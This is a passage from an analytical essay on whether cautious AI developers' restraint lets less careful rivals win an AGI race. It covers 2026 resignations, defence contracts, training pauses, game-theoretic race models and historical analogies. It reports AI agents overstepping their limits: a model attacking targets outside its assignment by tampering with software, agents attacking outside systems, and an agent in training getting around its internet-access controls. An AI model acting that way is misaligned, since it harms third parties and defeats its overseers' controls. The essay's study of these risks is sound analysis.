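Where they went matters even more. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build only superintelligence. Only Kokotajlo and Brundage stopped working for AI developers. The departures may have made OpenAI less careful, but three of the five cautious employees went to competitors. If Anthropic is the more careful company, as its founders intended, the moves there could even have improved the odds that a careful developer builds AGI first. These five cases are famous, though, and may not be representative, because people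 who quietly leave AI for other work don't get written up.

Some of the resignations in 2026 had more to do with misuse. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, published a farewell letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from many connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. Of the people discussed here, he comes closest to the person in the selection argument, who takes misuse seriously and leaves the field entirely. But his work was to make misuse harder, so his departure didn't remove anyone who was building more powerful models.

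The same month, Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared the ads would create a motive to manipulate users who had confided in the chatbot. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, quit over the company's new agreement with the Pentagon. She objected that OpenAI had not thought hard enough about surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

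Kalinowski's case is the clearest support for premise 2 among individuals, because she was building capabilities and left over what other people might do with them. But we don't know whether she was also unusually careful about accidents, and she left because her employer had signed a particular contract she thought was bad, not because of a general warning.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly. According to Alliancy, he warned that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Because his warning was about extinction, it is more relevant to accidents than to misuse.

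When someone who works on safeguards leaves, the company can keep developing AI just as fast but less carefully. In the earlier invented example, the accident risk rose from 25 to 30 percent when the cautious pair kept their speed but became twice as accident-prone. A wave of resignations could likewise raise the risk without changing which company is in front. Ben R., whose email Marginal Revolution printed, was worried about roughly this. The departures from safety teams support his worry more than they support the claim that whole companies drop out.

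### Refusing the Pentagon

Google and Anthropic have each turned down military work because of how the customer might use AI, but both kept building their most advanced models.

The first case was at Google, which won an 18-month contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon project started in 2017 to have AI detect and classify objects in images. According to Aiken and colleagues, thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 saying the company should not be in the business of war, and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and would turn down some kinds of government work in future.

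The project continued without Google. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, became the main contractor and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million to expand the system. The Pentagon therefore ended up with a supplier that had no objection to the work, as Ralph Merkle would have predicted. But Palantir wasn't trying to build AGI, while Google kept trying to through DeepMind. In 2025 Google also removed the promise not to develop AI for weapons from its principles.

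The effect of employees' objections depends heavily on the employer. In 2018 some Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract, but it kept the bid and won the contract in October 2019.

Anthropic objected less to defence work than Google's protesters did. In 2024 it arranged with Palantir to offer its model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies, and in 2025 it signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human involvement. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain,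 and Anthropic went to court.

OpenAI filled the gap within hours by announcing its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the deal contained similar limits, although it accepted the principle of any lawful use. After an outcry from OpenAI's staff and customers, Sam Altman conceded that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company changed the wording on surveillance, moving part of the way back towards the terms Anthropic had wanted.

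Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He objected to mass surveillance as misuse, because the system would work and the government would use it in a way he thought incompatible with democracy. He said today's models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is an objection about accidents, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. A company that objects on both grounds is what we would expect if premise 3 were true. But this is only one company, and it was already known for worrying about many kinds of risk.

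For AGI, the refusal counts against premise 2. Anthropic gave up a customer but kept building. It revealed Claude Mythos that April and has released several stronger models since. In the month of the dispute it reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, so it could survive losing a $200 million contract, although Hegseth's order threatened much more business than that. Premise 2 could be true for a smaller developer, which might have had to give up its principles to survive.

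Which companies supply the Pentagon could still affect who builds AGI. If governments end up funding or taking over the final stage of development, they will probably turn to the companies already working on their classified networks. A developer's refusal in 2026 might then exclude it from building AGI, even though it had expected to keep competing.

### Restricting access to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI finished GPT-6 Astra, a system it considered dangerous, and limited who could use it. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for cyberattack abilities in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later.

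The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic had similarly limited access to Mythos in April, giving it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. By June, Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.

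In both cases the company withheld the product from most customers and continued the research, as one would expect if fear of misuse limits access more than development. Astra fits this pattern imperfectly, because on 7 August, when OpenAI first said it could not rule out the Critical level, it also paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Fear of a dangerous ability therefore did slow some development, at least until the controls were in place. But OpenAI had to worry about thieves and the model itself as well as its customers, so the slowdown can't be attributed to fear of misuse alone.

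Filters do not address what a model might do without being asked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent.

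### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after AI agents took unauthorised actions, including attacks on outside computer systems. These pauses are evidence of how developers react to accidents, but only indirect evidence of how they respond to warnings about misuse. The companies were reacting to events on their own computers, which are much more persuasive than a written warning.

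In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, even though in February it had dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

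OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

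OpenAI imposed the cyber restrictions within a few weeks of stopping training, and both decisions involved the same family of models. It mostly limited customers when it feared what they would do with Astra, but stopped training when it feared what its agents would do. If developers generally behave this way, warnings about accidents are much more likely than warnings about misuse to make careful developers fall behind.

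Rivals kept releasing models. Meta released one with public weights on 10 August, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an experimental model on 21 August. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first, on 30 September, when OpenAI's broader pause had just begun. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, but noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

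This supports premise 4, that others carry on, but it doesn't show that anyone sped up to take advantage. A model that comes out in August has usually finished most of its training by July, so these companies would probably have released theirs anyway. The two companies that paused some of their training also didn't fall behind the careless ones. In early September, Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, one from each of the two, shared first place in the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was ahead.

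Pauses this short and partial could hardly have had a large selection effect. In the invented example, if the two cautious developers stop completely for two weeks while the incautious pair keep going, an incautious developer has about a 0.8 percent chance of finishing in that time, and the overall accident risk rises from 25 to 25.1 percent. The cautious pair could offset this increase by using the two weeks to cut their own accident risk from 10 percent to just under 9.8 percent. If they stopped for a year, the overall risk would rise to 27.7 percent, and they would have to learn much more about safety to justify the pause.

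Anthropic later delayed its next large model by at least six weeks, which is still at the short end of this range. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end, so it could hurt the company more than the August one did if rivals keep training throughout.

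## What race models and an experiment say about one developer's restraint

The pauses of 2026 were too short to show how rivals respond when a careful developer holds back for a year or more. Researchers have tried to work this out with race models, in which each developer chooses its speed or level of care knowing that its rivals are choosing too. The models can't predict what real companies will do, but they help show what must be true for one developer's restraint to do harm. They therefore test premises 4 and 5 of the selection argument (others fill the gap, and it matters who they are).

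### Care that depends on competition

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that much of the later work cites. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

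Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

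s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
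|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing how capable the teams are never makes the race safer. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that can see a strong rival just behind it will cut its precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70 percent risk. So a leader that lets its lead shrink can raise the risk of disaster even if it still wins, because it will take fewer precautions.

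A misuse warning can also backfire regardless of who drops out. If it comes with a demonstration, as Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos did, it reveals to rivals how far ahead the developer is. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

Misuse warnings can also raise enmity. If two teams that know nothing about each other's capability come to fear that the other would abuse AGI, and enmity (e) rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from zero to 50 percent. The same teams are still racing, but both are more reckless because each is more afraid of losing. This fits the view that fear of misuse makes developers speed up, though here it affects every team, not just the cautious ones.

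A warning about accidents has the opposite effect. Suppose a team values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −D. Rescaling these values so that a disaster counts as 0 and the team's own success as 1 gives an enmity of 1/(1 + D). If a warning raises D from 0 to 1, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and the two teams go from a 50 percent risk to none. (This calculation and the ones in the next two paragraphs extend the model and are not in the original.)

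The selection argument has even less support when a team holds back. If two teams have e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, and one commits to total safety, the other's best choice is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now win while taking more precautions. The less cautious team then wins two thirds of the time, and the overall risk falls from 50 to 12 percent. If one team quits altogether, the other has nobody to race and takes every precaution. With five teams, one departure lowers the risk only from 80 to 75 percent.

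These results depend on teams being careless only because they have rivals. Suppose instead that one team chooses a safety level of 0.5 whatever anyone else does, and the other always chooses 0.9. The risk is about 43 percent, and it rises to 50 percent if the careful team quits. The selection argument therefore requires incautious developers who would be careless even without rivals. Anthropic's reasons for weakening its promise to pause suggest that a developer's caution depends at least partly on competition.

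In the model, having fewer teams usually means less danger, but losing a team can increase the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is more likely to win when it has fewer rivals.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making people more afraid of an AGI catastrophe won't slow the race at all. He considers two players, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do it. Let p be the probability that the AGI is safe, V its value, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. If the AGI is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

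- leading: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- following: SpV − (1 − p)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from leading:

(1 − 2S)pV − I

D drops out because both players suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect which of them would rather go first.

For example, suppose an AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy, has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and leaves nothing for the follower. If each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, leading is worth 10 and following is worth −40. If each loses 1,000, leading is worth −350 and following −400. The gain from leading is 50 in both cases. In the second case, a player deploys AGI even though it expects to lose heavily, because it expects to lose even more by waiting. Tan calls the conditions that lead to this the suicide region. When the loss from a catastrophe is 100, players would deploy at an expected loss if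 the AGI was worth between 17 and 83. When it is 1,000, the range is 17 to 683.

If Tan is right, a warning about accidents has no effect on a developer that considers its rival equally safe. That would support the view that warnings change little. It would also undermine premise 2, because warnings would then deter no one, including careful developers.

The result changes if a developer thinks itself safer than its rival. Write p_self for the chance that its own AGI would be safe and p_rival for the chance that the rival's would be. If the follower gets nothing, the gain from leading becomes

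p_self × V − I + D × (p_self − p_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If the developer gives itself a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and its rival 50 percent, the premium is 10 when a catastrophe costs 100 and 100 when it costs 1,000. A premium of 10 is already enough to cover the whole expense of deployment, so the developer would be willing to go first even if AGI were worthless. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes such a developer want to hurry more. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all justified building AI quickly by suggesting that their rivals would handle it worse.

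The premium can also be negative. A developer that thought its rival safer would have a reason to let the rival go first, and a warning would strengthen that reason. So if everyone judged their own safety correctly, alarm about accidents would speed up the cautious and slow down the incautious, the reverse of the selection effect. But few developers are likely to admit that a rival is more careful, and if both sides think they are the safer one, both will hurry.

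Tan's D covers accidents, but most kinds of misuse need a different term. A ruler who uses AGI to dominate everyone else doesn't suffer the loss, so the loss doesn't cancel out when a developer compares leading with following. Suppose a rival whose AGI works has a 20 percent chance of using it to dominate, which would reduce the loser's payoff by 1,000. In the first example, that adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 120 to the gain from leading, which rises from 50 to 170. The gain rises even if the developer doesn't believe its own system is safer, as long as it prefers not to be dominated. Harm from terrorists is more like an accident, because it affects leader and follower alike and cancels out unless one of them would guard its AGI better.

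### Whether waiting lowers the risk

The cancellation assumes that somebody deploys at the same moment whether or not the first player holds back. Tan says that a player who waits has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe. Yet in his model, safety improves with research time according to the formula 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is the rate of learning. The two claims are consistent only under that assumption.

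If holding back delays deployment at all, the size of the catastrophe, D, matters again. Suppose that when one player declines to lead, the other deploys later, when its AGI has a 65 percent chance of being safe instead of 60. This reduces the gain from leading by D × 0.05. With D at 1,000, the reduction is 50, which exactly cancels the gain in the example. Under Tan's formula, if it took six years of research to reach 60 percent, reaching 65 would take another ten or eleven months. If D were larger, a shorter delay would be worthwhile.

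So a developer deciding whether to hold back needs to know how long its rival would take to deploy in its place. Premise 4 covers whether others will carry on, but not when they will finish. If the rival is ready and would deploy almost immediately, Tan's conclusion holds. If the rival is a year behind, or was hurrying only because it feared being overtaken, a worse catastrophe gives both developers more reason to wait.

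Other models that allow for this reach different results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full sprint, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate as alignment research and institutions catch up. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can't tell whether its rival is holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks at two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

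Tan discusses a third model, from the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. He replies that this model describes players deciding whether to start a race, while his own describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other is accelerating. The distinction is fair, but it means his result assumes much of premise 4 and so can't be evidence for it.

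Tan applies his reasoning to "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable AI disasters. He predicts that they won't slow the race unless they lead to new rules, and that they will speed up anyone who feels safer than their rivals. The accidents of summer 2026 were a small test of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training afterward, including Anthropic, whose founders meant it to be the more careful company. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because the pauses were short and Tan is writing about the final decision to deploy AGI.

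Tan's own solution is to restore the private cost of failure. A developer would have to deposit money before deploying an AGI, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan models this as a penalty that only the leader pays, and only if its AGI is unsafe, so it doesn't cancel out. The penalty also falls hardest on the least careful developers, and so would drive them out first. A penalty of 100 costs a developer 10 on average if its AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe, and 40 if it is 60 percent likely. Smaller penalties would still help, but closing the suicide region completely would take a penalty of twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay.

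The alternative is to share AGI's value. In the example with D at 1,000, the follower would have to receive about 49 percent of it before the players waited as long as they should. Tan also wants outside monitoring, though he expects it to work better early in the race than late. A leader that can see its rival is years away can take its time, but a rival that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that a leader takes less care the smaller it knows its lead to be.

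### One lab out of three

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies what happens when one lab holds back. His model has three AI labs and covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the labs choose how much goes to capability research.

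When all three labs race, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, they finish in 18 months, and together they run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they all had to follow the same rule, chosen to be best for them jointly, each would put in 0.06 percent, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent. Gan stresses that these numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put in 50 percent.

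The labs race mainly for a commercial prize. A lab with a year's head start on a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. As a result, a racing lab will delay another month only if doing so reduces the danger 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided together.

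The next table has what happens when one lab restrains itself and the other two respond as suits them best.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all three obey the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab nearly stops, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls 18 points to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Most of the fall comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk under Gan's formula would have been about 61 percent, so their response accounts for only about four of the 18 points.

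Rivals don't always slow down. When one lab eases off, the others become more likely to win the prize, and this pulls them in two directions. They have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason for care. But with three or more labs, a better chance of winning also means that extra speed gains them more. Gan shows that if a lab restrains itself slightly, its rivals speed up when

prize / stake < N × (N − 2)

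where N is the number of labs and the stake is what each lab keeps if everyone survives, whether or not it wins. With three labs, rivals speed up if the prize is less than three times the stake. His main scenario sets it at exactly three times, so slight restraint has almost no effect on rivals there. With four labs the figure is eight, and with five it is 15. With two it is zero, so a lone rival slows down however small the prize. One developer's restraint is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded field.

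If one of three labs quits, the other two put 11 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk falls from 75 to 53 percent. Gan assumes that two labs are as dangerous in total as three going at the same speed, so the whole improvement comes from weaker competition.

Gan's results are less encouraging if warnings only make labs spend more on safety. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because greater safety makes speed less risky. The risk would fall to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Gan sees the same weakness in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but lets each company choose its pace.

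Fear of misuse could also make the race worse, because a developer worried about terrorists has a strong reason to publish less. Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead. He doesn't model misuse, so he doesn't weigh the danger of open research against the benefit of ending the race.

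His model also depends heavily on AI becoming safer over time. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and racing labs would not choose it, nor would a common rule require it.

### The winner's care or everybody's

In Gan's model, a lab that holds back lowers the risk even though its rivals keep going. This doesn't refute the selection argument, because the model's three labs are equally dangerous, while the argument's central premise is that the developer who holds back is more careful than the ones who continue.

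We can partly restore that premise by assuming that the restrained lab is responsible for a tenth of the total danger at full speed instead of a third, and that its rivals slow down just as much as before. When the lab nearly stops, the risk then falls from 75 to about 67 percent, instead of to 57. A careful lab's restraint therefore reduces the risk by less, but it still doesn't increase it.

Restraint can't do harm directly in Gan's model, which adds up the danger from all the labs. Each lab can cause a catastrophe on its way to advanced AI, whoever gets there first, so removing any one of them removes some danger. *Racing to the Precipice* and the earlier worked example of the selection effect count only the winner's care, and which method is right matters more than any of the numbers.

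Suppose one cautious developer and two incautious ones are racing to build AGI, and all three are equally likely to finish first. The AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the cautious developer builds it, and a 40 percent chance if either of the others does. Nobody changes their behaviour when a rival leaves.

| Who builds AGI | Risk if only the first AGI matters | Risk if every developer's AGI adds its own |
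|---|---|---|
| All three developers | 30% | 68% |
| The cautious developer quits | 40% | 64% |
| One incautious developer quits | 25% | 46% |

If only the first AGI matters (middle column), losing the cautious developer raises the risk by ten points, and premise 5 is true. If every AGI adds its own danger (right-hand column), losing that developer lowers the risk by almost four points. In that case, who comes first doesn't matter, and the world is better off with fewer developers of either kind.

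The first AGI determines the outcome if it destroys everything, or if it is powerful enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous one later. Each new AGI adds to the danger if several developers build one within months of one another and a safe AGI can't protect people from an unsafe one, as Asya Bergal feared. The accidents of 2026 look more like the second case, since having Anthropic among the leading developers did nothing to prevent what OpenAI's agents did. But those systems weren't AGI, and a much more capable one might be able to do more to counter its rivals.

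With these numbers, the cautious developer's departure raises the overall risk if the chance that the first AGI determines the outcome is above about 26 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent should therefore still worry about the selection effect, though the expected increase in risk is only about three percentage points.

The right-hand column is also less reassuring if rivals react. If the two incautious developers hired the cautious developer's staff after it quit, hurried, and each became three percentage points more dangerous, that would cancel the benefit of its departure. In Gan's model, labs mostly slow down when a rival does, but his own condition allows for cases where they don't. And if the cautious developer's safety research was also making the others' systems less dangerous, its departure could raise the risk in either column.

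### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people recruited online to play a race of this sort. They played in pairs, each running a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

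The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2. The winner then risked a "setback" that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The loser got no prize but faced no setback.

The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data, and neither held up. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups. The researchers also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't.

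Players could gain a lot from a little risk in this game, which may help to explain the first result. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that player would face only a 10 percent chance of a setback and could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and splitting the prize. Choosing Unsafe in every round would be worth only about 12 units. Some unsafe play was therefore sensible at every level of risk, but many participants took much more risk than that.

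In the 10 percent group, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than in the other two. This suggests that the size of the danger has some effect. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds and looked only at choices after the first round.

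The opponent's behavior did seem to matter. Across 2,888 choices by 172 pairs, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to roughly 65 percent. If AI developers behave like this, one company's restraint would make its rivals somewhat more careful, and its haste would make them less careful. This weakly supports Gan's result that rivals slow down too, and is some evidence against the idea that they will carry on regardless.

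The finding is exploratory, because the researchers looked for it only after their predictions had failed. It is also weaker in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and a 50 percent chance would rise to only 57 percent. Some of the apparent copying may be two reckless people playing each other.

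The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this pattern was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, it disappeared or reversed. Every game also included a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without competition.

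The participants were members of the public playing for a few pounds, not developers who had spent years on a system. They couldn't quit the race, publish a promise or agree on a rule. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with up to five players, using AI language models in place of people. The models had no common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on how safely they played. Some could repeat the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and rewording the instructions could change their choices. The team included both of the original researchers, so this wasn't an independent check, and its results are weak evidence about human developers.

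The risk in the original experiment was also private, in that a player who won recklessly might lose their own earnings, but their opponent lost nothing extra. An AGI catastrophe would harm both the winner and its rival, and the cancellation in Tan's model depends on this shared harm. The experiment's setback was closer to the private penalty Tan recommends as a remedy, and raising its maximum from 60 to 90 percent did not change how people played.

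## What happened in other fields when cautious researchers held back

Scientists in other fields have held back from work they thought dangerous when careers and sometimes wars were at stake, rather than a few pounds. In some of those fields a less careful person or country then went ahead, as we would expect from the selection argument. But the warning was to blame only if, without it, the careful group would have gone first or made the newcomer's work pointless. And the case resembles a race to AGI only if going first brought a lasting lead.

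### Gene-edited babies

In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, gathered a small group in Napa, California, to discuss editing human embryos. Biologists call this germline editing because the changes can pass to the resulting person's children. Two months later the group published an appeal in Science that strongly discouraged anyone from trying it in patients yet. Edward Lanphier and four colleagues went further in Nature and asked scientists not to edit human embryos even in the laboratory. They worried about accidents, because the effects on later generations were unpredictable, and about misuse, because others might exploit the research for changes with no medical purpose.

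Some laboratories in China and the United States kept editing embryos for research, but the leading ones didn't try to produce a baby. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples for an attempt in 2017, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He wanted to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child.

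He Jiankui had certainly heard the warnings, because he attended a workshop on the subject that Doudna helped organise in Berkeley in 2017. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade what he did, and official investigators concluded that he had forged his ethics approval.

Careful scientists held back and a careless one, He Jiankui, went ahead, but it is much less clear that he went ahead because they held back. The careful laboratories had good technical reasons to wait, because CRISPR sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place and often left an embryo with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Anyone who took those problems seriously would probably not have produced a baby by 2018, with or without an appeal in Science. At most, their restraint gave He the chance to be first.

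He Jiankui's lead in embryo editing was soon of little use. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Eighteen scientists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium, and China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. American start-ups announced in 2025 that they would work on embryo editing, but by then they had newer tools and little to learn from his work.

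A court could punish He Jiankui after the fact because his experiment directly affected only a few children. A court might not be able to punish an AGI's owner if the AGI had already caused a catastrophe or put its owner beyond the reach of courts.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles spread in the stratosphere. Researchers at Harvard planned a small outdoor experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release at most a couple of kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, and measure how the particles behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the technology was too dangerous to develop and would give polluters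 an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having released any material.

Meanwhile Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two balloons in Mexico in April 2022, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. They had no tracking instruments on board, so he couldn't say whether they had reached the stratosphere. He then founded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" to pay for more balloons. Mexico responded by announcing that it would ban such experiments.

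The dates make it hard to say that Harvard would otherwise have released particles first. Iseman's launches came a year after the Swedish cancellation but two years before Harvard gave up. If the Swedish test had gone well, Harvard's first release might have followed in 2022, at about the same time as his. A successful Harvard flight would also have given him no reason to hold off, because Harvard wanted to find out what the particles do, while his company, Make Sunsets, wanted to start cooling the planet.

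Researchers who held back from releasing a few grams of material into the stratosphere did not give up a lead in solar geoengineering. Cooling the planet noticeably would take millions of tonnes every year, and a few grams bring nobody closer to that. Better-funded groups have since entered the field, and not all of them are careless. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that included small outdoor tests, and Stardust, a private company, raised $60 million.

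Stigma may still have done some harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) describes how serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots, because working on it makes them look like crackpots too. An important area can then lose the best researchers. Ben R.'s email expressed a similar fear about AI. In geoengineering, the public saw an amateur's balloons before it saw a careful experiment, which can only have made the subject look less respectable.

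### The atomic bomb

Fear of misuse led the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd first to hold back and later to hurry. He had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for years. When German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he asked physicists abroad to stop publishing on fission so that Hitler's scientists would learn less. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published in the spring of 1939. His refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as in the unilateralist's curse. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about uranium.

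That August, Szilárd drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support American work on uranium. Belfield (2022) presents what followed as a cautionary tale in *Are you really in a race?*. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, and fear of a German bomb drove its scientists, especially the Jewish refugees. But the German government had decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942. It expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the labour and materials elsewhere. Belfield adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. If that influenced the decision, fear of an accident helped restrain even an incautious government.

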